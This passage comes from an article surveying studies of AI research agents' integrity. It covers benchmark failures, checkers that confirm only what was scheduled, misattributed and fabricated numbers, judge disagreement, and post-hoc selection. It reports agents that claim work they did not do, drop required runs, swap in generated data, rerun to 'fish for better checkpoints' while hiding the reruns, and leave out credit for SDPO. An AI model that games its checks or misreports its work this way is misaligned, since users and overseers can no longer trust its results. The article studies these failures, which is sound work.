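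| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% | 7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% | 5.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% | 13.9 |

The most common fault was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which the judge found in 90 submissions. In 85, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed that the agent had completed work it had not. Many submissions had more than one of these faults. Only two presented hard-coded results as if a program had computed them.

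The agents did even worse on completeness. Only one of the 135 submissions, from GPT-6 Astra, contained everything the specification required. The required files or records, such as training logs for each random seed and a dated plan from before the evaluation runs, were inadequate in 128 submissions. Every submission fell short of the scientist's standard in some way, and 83 missed the scientific targets.

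Some of these failures may be the benchmark's fault. According to the researchers' notes on individual runs, reference data for one materials-science problem was missing from the agents' files, and the rules forbade generating a replacement. In another run, the agent loaded and analysed prediction files that were missing from the folder the researchers later collected, and it is unclear from the notes who lost them. For a third problem, the rubric was stricter than the specification, although according to the paper the specifications state every condition in full. These cases weaken the claim that no agent could finish any of the 15 problems, but they do much less to excuse the integrity failures, because an agent can report missing data honestly.

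### The checker that reported 41 of 41

In the quantum algorithm task, Claude Fable 5 had to replace a mathematical weight function with a better one. Its plan included eight runs to survey four other families of weight function, each with the parameter n_k set to 6 and then 7. But the script that started the experiments scheduled these families only at n_k = 7. The run record contains no decision to drop the other four runs, so the omission was probably an oversight.

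The agent later wrote a completion checker that imported the launcher's list of runs instead of reading the plan. The checker looked for an output from each run on that list and found them all.

The agent reused the checker in a later review, after promising "hard evidence for every item". It also confirmed that the paper compiled, that 16 checks of its derivation passed, and that the text contained no leftover markers such as "TODO". None of these checks could reveal the missing runs. The plan was in the same folder as the checker, and the task specification required the runs to match the plan.

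The agent's checker looked for scheduled runs that had no output and found none. An independent checker would have looked for planned runs that had no output, and would have found the four at n_k = 6, which had never been scheduled.

| What to compare | What the comparison can find |
|---|---|
| The scheduled runs with the outputs | Runs that crashed or saved nothing |
| The planned runs with the outputs | Planned runs that the launcher left out |
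| The task specification with the plan | Required work that the agent never planned |
| The settings in each log with the plan | Runs that finished but tested the wrong thing |

Fable 5 made only the first comparison. The others need a plan that nobody has changed since the experiments began, because an agent that can edit the plan can remove the evidence of a gap. To guard against this in another run, Claude Opus 4.8 stored a checksum of its plan (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file) and later confirmed that it still matched.

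The four missing runs were part of a side survey, so their absence may not have affected the main result. The main result had a larger problem that counting finished runs could not reveal. The scientist wanted the new weight function to have a lower scaling exponent, so that the resources it needs would grow more slowly as the required precision rises. One of the agent's fits gave the old function an exponent of 4.0 with a standard error of 31.3, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. A simpler fit gave 1.76 for the old function and 1.75 for the new one. The agent honestly reported that the difference was not measurable at the sizes it could simulate, but the submission still missed its target.

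### What the run records showed

Lee and colleagues inspected 64 runs, chosen at random from an earlier set of 105 submissions. They found lenient self-verification in 58 of them. In 34 of the 64, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall instead of trying to fix it. In 21 of the 64, it replaced required work with something smaller or easier without permission.

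On a quantum problem, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped two of eight required runs, and its own check missed the omission. The task required results for two chip layouts, A and B, on four test problems. For layout A, the agent ran only two of the four. The other two would have taken a lot of compute, so it instead argued that their results would match those of an existing baseline. Its script listed all eight combinations but checked only that the four for layout B were present. The agent then marked both layouts as passed.

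A check can also pass because it has no data to examine. Claude Fable 5 wrote a script to count how many of 136 simulated conditions would change category under an idealised version of a theory. The script returned zero because the columns it needed were empty. The agent found the error only because a later line of the same script crashed on the empty data. The repaired script returned 107.

Many of the agents' final checks tested the form of the paper more than its content, counting pages, compile errors, undefined references and placeholder words. Claude Opus 4.8 declared one table complete, then discovered hundreds of steps later that the table listed only 17 of the 27 features in its method. The agent reported that reading the finished paper from start to end revealed nine substantive errors that its keyword searches could not find. Claude Opus 5 corrected an error formula in one part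 of its code, left the old formula in the part that drew the figure, and declared the figure fixed. Its verification script then reported that all checks had passed.

Claude Opus 5, an AI model, proposed the examples behind the figure of 58 out of 64, and three of the researchers then judged each one. They agreed at once on 156 of 192 verdicts and settled the other 36 by discussion. The count shows that the habit is widespread, but not how much damage it does, because the label covers both serious errors and nearly harmless ones. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 falsely said that all its methods had ten runs each. One baseline had only one run, but it always gives the same answer, so nine more would have added nothing. According to the notes, several of the lenient checks also did not cause the submission's failure in grading.

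All six runs without lenient self-verification came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 12 runs in the sample. The researchers found lenient self-verification in all 52 runs by the other agents. The paper says the sample covers all nine agents, but its list of inspected runs includes only seven of them. The list omits GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the three agents that ever passed the integrity check.

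### More time and more reviews

Longer runs did not produce better submissions. Lee and colleagues compared pairs of agents on the same problem and found that the slower agent met a smaller share of the conditions more often than it met a larger share, by an average of 31 percentage points on the integrity rubric and 32 on the other. This mostly reflects which agents are slow. GPT-6 Astra was both the fastest and the most reliable, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took a median of 19.5 hours per run and never passed the integrity check.

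When the researchers compared runs by the same agent on different problems, they found no clear link between time and quality. Harder problems might take longer, which could hide a benefit of extra time, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues also found no effect of running time on integrity after accounting for both the agent and the problem. Neither analysis is an experiment that gives the same agent more time on the same problem, so extra time could still help in some cases.

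The review rounds have a similar limit. They give an agent another chance to find its mistakes, but they end when the agent is satisfied. An agent that trusts a faulty checker can run it in every round and get the same answer. The reviews also worked less well for some of the Claude-based agents, because the program's completion check failed to run much more often for them than for the other Claude-based agents. This may have put them at a disadvantage. In one run by Claude Fable 5, the check failed five times with the same technical error.

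*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a separate study in which agents ignored explicit rules about how often to use AI self-review tools. When they received negative feedback, they added caveats to their findings and continued in the same unpromising direction.

### Whether newer models solve the problem

The newer models passed the integrity check more often. Claude Opus 5 never passed, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed four times. OpenAI's agents passed six times with GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 times with GPT-6 Astra. If this trend continues, most submissions from the best agents could soon pass.

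The strict pass rule makes the differences between the best agents look larger than they are. There are about 18 integrity conditions per submission. If an agent meets each condition with probability q, and the conditions are independent, it meets all of them with probability

q¹⁸

The calculated pass rate is 67% for an agent that meets 97.8% of conditions and 16% for one that meets 90.4%. The actual pass rates were 73% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for Claude Opus 5.5, a similar gap. One small misstatement is enough to fail a submission, so a failure does not mean the paper's main result is false.

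The six agents that never passed would still fail every time if the pass mark were 90% of the conditions instead of all of them. They missed at least a third of the conditions on average. Of all 135 submissions, 104 would still fail at the lower mark.

Relying on one judge model is a more serious weakness. GPT-6 Astra graded its own submissions along with everyone else's, and a judge may overlook mistakes it would make itself. But a tie between its four gradings counted as a failure, which may have made some results too harsh. The paper's breakdown by type of fault accounts for at most two of GPT-6 Astra's four failures, and ties might explain the others. A different judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 12 of 30 submissions, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six of the same 30, although Claude Opus 5.5 also found the OpenAI agents' work the cleanest. Still, 93 submissions would fail even if the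 true number of passes were twice the official 21.

The researchers compared the judge with human experts, but not on integrity. They gave scientists three anonymous AI-written follow-ups to their own papers and asked whether each one met its goal, what its main weaknesses were and how it compared with the original. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about missed goals and with 83% of their criticisms about major weaknesses that the rubrics covered. This is good evidence that the judge notices faults that scientists notice, but weaker evidence that it doesn't invent faults, because the comparison started from the scientists' criticisms. None of the three questions required tracing numbers to logs or comparing the paper with its code, so the study doesn't directly test the count of 114 integrity failures.

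GPT-6 Astra's 11 passes, if accurate, show that its papers mostly describe its work truthfully, but not that it did all the work. Only one of its 15 submissions was complete under the strict rule, and eight were at least 90% complete. Nobody has published an inspection of its run records like the one for the older agents, so it is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra checks its work better or makes fewer mistakes. Someone who receives a finished paper from such an agent still has to compare it with the original task.

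## Tracing each reported number to its source

An auditor who doubts a number in an AI-written paper should ask which run produced it. Searching the agent's files for the number is easier but proves little, because a research project records thousands of values and the number can match one by chance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this search on papers from the benchmark in the previous section, and it accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that lacked proper support. When they altered reported numbers slightly to make them certainly wrong, about 88% still matched something in the files.

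### Where the wrong numbers came from

Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed all 540 judgments by the benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Astra, condition by condition. The judge found that papers failed 52% of the conditions checking whether the paper matches its code and 38% of those checking whether numbers trace to a recorded result, but only 1% of those checking for hard-coded values. In typical failures, a paper claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

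A failed condition does not show where a wrong number came from, so the researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand.

| Label | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity in the paper | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value appears only for something else, such as another experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
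| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the extraction went wrong | 45 |

Of the 53 numbers without proper support, 47 (89%) existed in the agent's files. The researchers had deliberately sampled more of the numbers that their automatic checker could certify, and correcting for this lowered the share to 81%.

One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed method, but in the files that value was a standard deviation from a different ablation run. Another credited its own method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. In other cases, the agent reported the result of a single seed as the average over three.

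The four-in-five figure may overstate misattribution. One of the "wrong source" numbers was 1.57, a multiplier for the extra gates in a quantum circuit, and it matched a log line for a step that took 1.57 seconds. The agent may never have looked at that line. If 88% of deliberately wrong values match something by chance, most invented numbers would too, and an annotator could label them "wrong source" instead of "not found". But only a few of the labelled numbers had such unrelated matches, so misattribution is still the most likely explanation for most of them.

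A number marked "not found" was not necessarily fabricated either. The agent may have calculated it while writing and never saved it, and some of the six numbers came from earlier publications.

Both annotators belonged to the research team. They agreed on 41 of the 48 numbers they both labelled, and on 45 after one of them corrected four labels that broke the written rules.

### How the checker works

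Alfaqeeh and colleagues built their checker without a language model, so it always gives the same answer for the same files. It extracts decimals, percentages and numbers in scientific notation from the paper, and skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years. It then searches for each extracted number in the logs and result files, but not in the paper, the code or the agent's notes, because a number the agent typed there is not evidence that an experiment produced it.

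The checker begins by matching values at the precision the paper uses. A recorded value u matches a reported value v with d decimal places if

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

A reported 0.8749 therefore matches a recorded 0.87487. For percentages the checker also tries 100 × u, so 8.04% matches 0.0804.

Next it compares words. Let C be the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper: the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption. Let E be the set of words in the record's labels and file path. The score is

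s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

The numerator counts the shared words, and the denominator lowers the score of long, generic labels that share words with almost everything. The checker keeps the record with the highest score, which must be at least 0.12. For example, if C has 12 words and E has 6, two shared words give a score of 0.14 and one gives 0.07.

Finally, the checker tests whether the match could be a coincidence. It creates ten decoys by moving the reported value up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in the last decimal place, and scores each one the same way. It certifies the number only if no decoy scores as high. In a file full of similar numbers with similar labels, a false value would often match just as well.

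One of the papers reported that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two records matched this value. The better match was 0.87487, recorded as "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38. The checker certified the number because none of the decoys, which ranged from 0.8739 to 0.8759, scored as high. The human label was also "traceable".

Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result of a model that worked on raw sensor data. The files contained 24 matching values, so a simple search would have accepted the number. The checker did not certify it, because the best match, a setting in a training configuration, scored 0.11, below the cutoff of 0.12. The human label was "wrong source", because none of the matches was the result the sentence described. One more shared word would probably have lifted the score above the cutoff.

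### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, 78 were traceable (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%). On submissions that the researchers set aside until they had finalized the rules, 27 of 29 were traceable. But the checker certifies only about 23% of the numbers in these papers.

The word comparison raised the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77% to 92%. The decoys did not raise it further in the labelled sample, where few numbers seemed to be invented. But they cut the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%, so they should help more with an agent that makes numbers up.

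A number traced to its source can still come from a bad experiment. Jr. AI Scientist got inflated scores by normalising within each batch, and those scores could pass a tracing check because the code did produce them.

An uncertified number is often correct. The checker did not certify 126 of the labelled claims, but 80 of those were traceable. A reader who treated all 126 as false would reject 80 supported numbers to catch 46 unsupported ones.

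The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases the checker found the right record, but the score fell just below the threshold, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and only some of its words described the one being checked. In six cases decoys matched as well as the right record, and in 18 a different record scored higher. All 37 misses were problems with labels and wording, and none suggests that the agent misreported anything.

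### A language model as verifier

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching records for each number. Claude recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, compared with 49% for the checker on the same sample. But Claude also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all of them misattributed, while the checker accepted seven.

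That comparison makes Claude look worse than it is, because Claude accepted about twice as many numbers as the checker did. On the 129 claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, 89% of the numbers that each accepted were traceable (91 of 102 for Claude and 51 of 57 for the checker). Claude's rate would probably be somewhat lower across a whole paper, because the sample contained a larger share of the easy cases that the checker certifies.

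The two methods work best together. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable. When Claude accepted a number that the checker had not certified, Claude was right 80% of the time. That is accurate enough for choosing which numbers a person should review first, but not for replacing human review.

### Which agents' numbers are traceable

The researchers ran the checker on 99 submissions, which contained 14,577 numbers. On average it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents.

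Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the OpenAI agents' numbers are much more traceable than the other agents'. They argue that the checker recognises every agent's traceable numbers equally well, since it found about half of them for both GPT-5.6 Sol and the others. But a checker that finds only half of an agent's traceable numbers could hardly certify 63% of all that agent's numbers. The rates probably match because the researchers aimed for a sample with about 40% certified numbers from each submission, whatever the true share was. Some of the gap between agents may therefore reflect clearer labels in the OpenAI agents' files.

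GPT-6 Astra, as judge, rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers, even though 99% of them appear somewhere in its files. Only about 2.4 of the judge's conditions per submission cover tracing numbers, so it may have checked a few headline results, which were right, and missed problems in the rest of the paper. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis because they have not labelled enough of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers to test it.

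### Tracing numbers while writing the paper

A system can also tie each number to its source before the paper is finished. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores every result in a registry that the writing agent can read but not change. The system fills the draft's tables from the registry, then compares each number in the draft with the entries for the same experimental condition. It rejects the draft if a number in the abstract or the results has no match, and replaces unmatched numbers elsewhere with a visible placeholder.

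This should stop an agent from crediting its own method with the baseline's score. But the registry stores the mean, the standard deviation and the individual seed results for each condition. Unless the system also checks which of these the sentence describes, it could accept a standard deviation reported as a mean, or one seed's result reported as an average. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found both errors in their sample.

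Google's ScientistOne links each factual claim to its source as it drafts, such as a line in a log or an entry in a score file, and checks the claims again in the finished text. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, audited 75 papers from this system and four others. They re-ran each submitted program and compared its score with the one in the paper. The scores matched in all 12 ScientistOne papers that they could check this way, but in only 42% of papers from the worst of the other systems. The developers ran this audit themselves, and it covers only the main score, so it would not reveal an invented ablation like those in Jr. AI Scientist's papers.

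### What FabScore counts as fabrication

The most widely applicable figure for fabrication comes from FabScore, a tool whose lead researcher also led MLR-Bench. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent list the numerical results and figures in each paper, read the code and logs, and run the code if reading was not enough. Of 6,978 claims in 144 AI-generated papers, the agent verified 50.0%, could not verify 28.8% and classified 21.2% as fabricated.

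"Fabricated" here means that the paper conflicts with its data, code or results, even if the agent ran a real experiment. The tool's instructions classify a number from the wrong model or run as "result fabrication", but Alfaqeeh and colleagues distinguish such errors from fabrication. Missing code alone never counts as fabrication. So the two methods would often classify the same number differently.

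| What happened | Hand label | FabScore verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The paper reports a real number from the wrong run | Wrong source | Result fabrication |
| The code writes a made-up number to the results file under the right name | Probably traceable | Experiment fabrication |
| The code calculates the metric with the wrong formula | Probably traceable | Experiment fabrication |
| The results file contains the number, but the code that produced it is missing | Traceable | Insufficient evidence |
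| The files contain neither code nor results | Not found | No code files |

Experiment fabrication accounts for 1,174 of the 1,479 fabricated claims. In 44.6% of those, simulated or hard-coded values replaced part of the experiment. Including cases where synthetic data replaced real data brings the count to about 590, or roughly 8% of all claims. This count is closer to what most people mean by fabrication, but it is approximate because a language model sorted the claims by cause. Much of the rest consists of wrong formulas, steps that differ from the paper's description, and ordinary bugs.

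Only 3.0% of the claims were result fabrications, and 86% of these conflicted with stored logs or results. One paper reported a change of about 10 percentage points where its results file had 2.2. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found far more reporting errors. After correction for sampling, 23% to 31% of the numbers in their papers lacked proper support, and most of those were misattributed. The two studies examined different papers and also counted errors differently. If a claim has several faults, FabScore records only the earliest, in the order data, experiment, result, so a misreported number from a faulty experiment counts as experiment fabrication.

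The 21.2% also depends on which model runs the tool. Human experts checked the fabrications the tool reported in 30 papers. They confirmed 142 of 144 (98.6%) with Claude Code as the coding agent and 270 of 337 (80.1%) with OpenAI's Codex, which made more false accusations but found nearly twice as many real cases. The developers used Claude Code for the full study because it made fewer false accusations, and they did not measure how many fabrications it missed. The Codex result suggests that Claude Code missed nearly half or more, so the true rate may be well above 21.2%, even by the tool's own definition.

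The rate also depends on which papers are tested. It was above 50% for MLR-Agent, the simple system from MLR-Bench, and 0.4% for FARS, the system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. Chen and colleagues also tested 54 submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference where AI systems were the main authors. FabScore reported at least one fabrication in 59.3% of the accepted papers and 81.5% of the rejected ones. The conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 13.8% of the claims that FabScore flagged, mostly after finding contradictions within the paper and very rarely after comparing the paper with its code.

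The measured rate for a single system can vary widely, as it did for FARS. FabScore found fabrications in three of 30 FARS papers (10%). In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked volunteer experts to review 140 of the system's papers with access to the code, logs and raw output. The experts formally flagged integrity problems in 39 papers (27.9%), although the system checks its numbers against the source files before it finishes a paper. Their definition was broader than FabScore's and included false citations and flawed experimental designs. They flagged a violation in 16.7% of their 282 reviews, but 44.0% of the reviews described at least one problem on the audit's list.

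### How the judge changes the failure rate

Two judges can disagree even when they apply the same rubric. Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 submissions for integrity using the official instructions and conditions, and passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 passed seven submissions that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

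The judges were closer on individual conditions. On average, GPT-6 Astra marked about 16% of the integrity conditions in a submission as failed, and Claude marked 11%. Because a submission fails if it fails any one condition, a slightly more lenient judge can pass many more submissions.

Nobody resolved the disagreements by hand, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate. Claude might have favoured agents built on its own company's models. It failed 8.1% of their conditions, while GPT-6 Astra failed 16.7%, the largest gap in percentage points. But the gap was proportionally larger for the OpenAI agents, where Claude failed 1.3% and GPT-6 Astra failed 3.5%. The differences between companies could also be due to chance, and the two judges ran in different software with different access to files.

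Some of the disagreement may come from random variation in each judge's verdicts. Alfaqeeh and colleagues discount this because each judge rarely gave the same submission different verdicts, but Claude had graded only four of the 30 submissions more than once. In a larger test by Lee and colleagues, both judges graded the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra reached the same verdict on integrity all four times for 86.5% of them, and Claude did so for only 69.2%. A second round of grading could well have changed some of Claude's 12 passes.

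The benchmark's headline figure, that 114 of 135 submissions failed on integrity, therefore comes from one judge under an all-or-nothing rule. The 30 regraded submissions can't provide a corrected figure, because the researchers deliberately included many that had passed. The ranking of the companies is better supported, because both judges put the OpenAI agents first, the Anthropic agents second and the open-weight models last.

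## Detecting choices made after seeing the results

A paper's conclusion can be false even when every number in it traces to the right log. This happens when a person or a program looks at many results and reports only the dataset, metric or run that came out best. Researchers call this post-hoc selection. It is hard to detect because the paper leaves out the results that would weaken its claim.

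### Twenty runs of the same method

Suppose an existing method scores 70% on a test, and an agent invents a method that is exactly as good. Training involves chance, so the new method's score varies between runs, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the agent runs it 20 times, the best run will score 71.9% on average. If the agent reports only that run, its paper will show an average gain of 1.9 points that is due to chance.

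Tracing the number back to the log would not expose this, because the log contains 71.9% under the right name and the code does what the paper describes. Rerunning the code with the same random seed may well give 71.9% again. Only rerunning it with new seeds would bring the average back to 70%.

The 20 attempts can also be different comparisons instead of reruns. Five datasets, two metrics and two baselines allow 20 comparisons. If there is no real improvement and each comparison independently has a 5% chance of appearing to show one, at least one will do so 64% of the time.

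Running a method many times is good practice if the paper reports the average. Reporting only the best run can be fair too, if the paper says so. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark for innovation by AI agents, openly reports each agent's best score over three runs, so readers know to expect somewhat inflated scores. A fair comparison also has to give the baseline the same number of attempts.

### Four tests on an invented task

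In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo and colleagues tested whether research agents make such choices. To know what honest work would look like, they invented a task in which a program learns to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a fixed rule. They gave the task to two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, and ran a separate test for each of four faults.

The first fault was choosing an easy benchmark. The researchers offered 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty and had each system plan its study 1,000 times with the best known scores listed and 1,000 times without them. Without the scores, AI Scientist-v2 spread its choices almost evenly, with 18% going to the easy datasets. That share rose to 47% when the scores were listed. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four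 datasets on the list, however the list was ordered. This is a poor way to choose a benchmark, but it does not systematically make the results look better.

The second fault was data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training. The researchers made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong without telling the systems. A program that has learned the rule perfectly then agrees with only about 80% or 70% of the labels, so a much higher score means something is wrong.

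AI Scientist-v2 exceeded the limit by a wide margin in four of 20 runs, scoring 100% in three and 97.5% in the other. The researchers found no leakage in its code, but the system had replaced the supplied data with a small sample or with data it had generated. A random sample would contain the same share of wrong labels, so the perfect scores probably came from generated data with clean labels. Undark (2026), a science magazine, reports that both systems' papers seem to have sometimes claimed to use the original dataset when the systems had used an invented one.

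Not every substitution produced a score high enough to expose it. In a fifth run, AI Scientist-v2 also changed the data but scored 80.3%, within the normal variation around the limit. Agent Laboratory once tested on generated data and scored 66%, below the limit of 70%. In both cases, someone had to read the code to find the problem.

The third fault was choosing a flattering metric. Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable ones. Shape-weighted accuracy gives a sequence more weight if it contains more different shapes:

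shape-weighted accuracy = (sum of c over correctly classified sequences) / (sum of c over all sequences)

Here c is the number of different shapes in a sequence. Colour-weighted accuracy uses the number of different colours instead. Suppose one sequence has four shapes and one colour, another has one shape and four colours, and a program classifies only the second correctly. Its shape-weighted accuracy is 1/5, or 20%, and its colour-weighted accuracy is 4/5, or 80%.

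The researchers controlled which metric would look worse by mislabelling sequences with many shapes or many colours. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of the instructions, rather than switching to whichever metric looked better. When the instructions listed shape-weighted accuracy first, it reported shape-weighted accuracy alone in all 20 runs, including the ten where that metric was the less flattering one. When they listed colour-weighted accuracy first, it usually reported both metrics. It dropped the less flattering one in three of those 20 runs, too few to establish a pattern.

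AI Scientist-v2 reported both metrics in 22 of 40 runs. In 16 others it reported neither and used substitutes such as the training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse in either system, but a substitute metric can mislead a reader who doesn't know which metrics the task required.

### How an internal reward selects lucky results

The fourth test concerned post-hoc selection. Both systems run several versions of an experiment and have a language model choose which one to develop or report. In Agent Laboratory, the model gives each version a score between 0 and 1. In AI Scientist-v2, it compares all the versions and picks one. In both systems, the model can see how each version scored on the test data.

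Researchers normally divide data into three parts. They fit the program on the training data, choose between versions on the validation data, and use the test data once, at the end, to measure how well the chosen version does on examples that played no part in the choice. Letting test scores influence the choice defeats that purpose, because the winner's score will tend to be too high.

To find out whether the choice of version depended on test scores, Luo and colleagues took five versions of each project that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and changed nothing else. A selector that ignored the test scores would make the same choices in both cases.

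| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

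Each column covers 200 choices. AI Scientist-v2 never chose the lowest-ranked version with the original scores, but chose it about half the time when that version had the best test score.

Some of these choices would look sensible to a researcher. A program that does well in training but badly on the test may have memorised its training data, so preferring another version is natural. But the researcher would then need new test data to measure that version. The experiment used artificial conflicts between validation and test scores, which usually agree in ordinary projects. The table therefore shows that the selectors respond to test scores, but not how much this inflates a typical result. A developer can avoid the problem by hiding the test scores until the system has made its final choice.

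### What a reviewer cannot see in the paper

A paper that reports the best of 20 runs can be identical to one that reports the only run its system made. To measure how much this matters, Luo and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for each of the four faults in the same projects twice, once from the paper alone and once with the execution logs and code as well. For each fault they assembled 200 cases, half of them faulty, and planted faults by hand where the systems had produced too few.

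According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the version of the study published in 2026 gives an accuracy of 53.7% from the paper alone and 81.5% with the logs and code. Both figures are higher than in the 2025 preprint, which also showed greater accuracy with the logs and code.

The preprint also separates missed faults from false alarms. Given only the paper, the model flagged 47% of the faulty cases and 44% of the sound ones, so its warnings barely distinguished the two. Given the logs and code as well, it flagged 78% of the faulty cases and 30% of the sound ones. It caught 32% of the cases of post-hoc selection from the paper alone and 67% when it also had the logs and code.

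An automated reviewer that reads only the paper cannot rule out that a result was selected. A better model might notice an implausible score or a strange choice of metric, but it still could not count runs that the paper leaves out. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) similarly concludes that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool for reviewing papers, cannot be trusted in isolation.

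Even with logs and code, the model is still unreliable at detecting faults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain a given fault. At the preprint's rates, the model would flag 78 of those and 270 of the 900 papers without the fault, so only 22% of its warnings would be right. A warning is therefore only a reason for a person to look at the logs.

### Fishing for better checkpoints

The systems that Luo and colleagues tested ran on models from 2025, but newer models have done the same thing more openly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which an agent must invent a new way of training a language model that beats a strong existing method. The researchers compared the agents' gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique that trains a model on its own earlier mistakes.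 Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

Both agents struggled to make progress and began to repeat nearly identical training runs. Each run saves several versions of the model, called checkpoints, and every checkpoint is another chance of a lucky score. The transcripts show that both agents recognised that repeating runs would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

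After the researchers excluded the gains from reruns, Fable 5's technique gave no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Because the second figure also adjusts for the slower training, the drop doesn't show how much the reruns alone had added.

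The write-ups also explained the new mechanisms in detail, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the existing methods behind them. No rerun would reveal this fault. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its write-up never mentioned the technique, although the model had searched the starting code for "SDPO". An auditor has to remove the parts of such a method one at a time and test again to find out which part produces the gain.

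This early evidence comes from one research problem, so it can't show how often agents behave this way. The reruns are well established, because the transcripts record them along with the agents' reasons. Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating on purpose or were confused, but readers have to discount the scores in either case.

### Two papers graded by experts on the question

An agent can also change its research question until some result looks worth reporting. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. They then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the agents' work, a method they call shadow evaluation. These reviewers were well placed to notice a changed question because they had spent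 months on the original.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent six days, $3,000 for model fees and a separate budget for GPUs. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. The reviewers gave the first paper a 2 and the second a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

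David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper on personas, wrote that its results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". The record of the run makes this plausible. The agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but settled on one method after five hours because of early positive results. When a later test found no effect, the agent dropped its planned headline and built the paper around a negative finding. Another experiment then overturned that finding.

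A good researcher should drop a claim that fails a test. Replacing it with a claim suggested by the data is risky, because the new claim needs its own test on other data. Africa's remark is also an expert's reading of the paper rather than a count of the analyses the agent discarded.

Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the second paper and objected that the agent had concluded no signal from inside the model could work after a few had failed. During that run, when a repeat of the experiment on another model seemed to contradict the paper's finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. It was right to check, but an agent that checks only unwelcome results this closely will miss errors that favour its conclusion.

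Both agents also selected among their reviews. They could consult three outside AI reviewing tools and a reviewer of their own, which did not accept a draft in any of its 15 rounds. The most lenient, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. A reader who saw only those reports would have mistaken the most favourable review for a typical one.

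The two reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are a very small sample, although another run with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. The AI reviewers raised many of the same faults as the experts, but listed them among minor complaints. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognise bad work or reject nearly everything.

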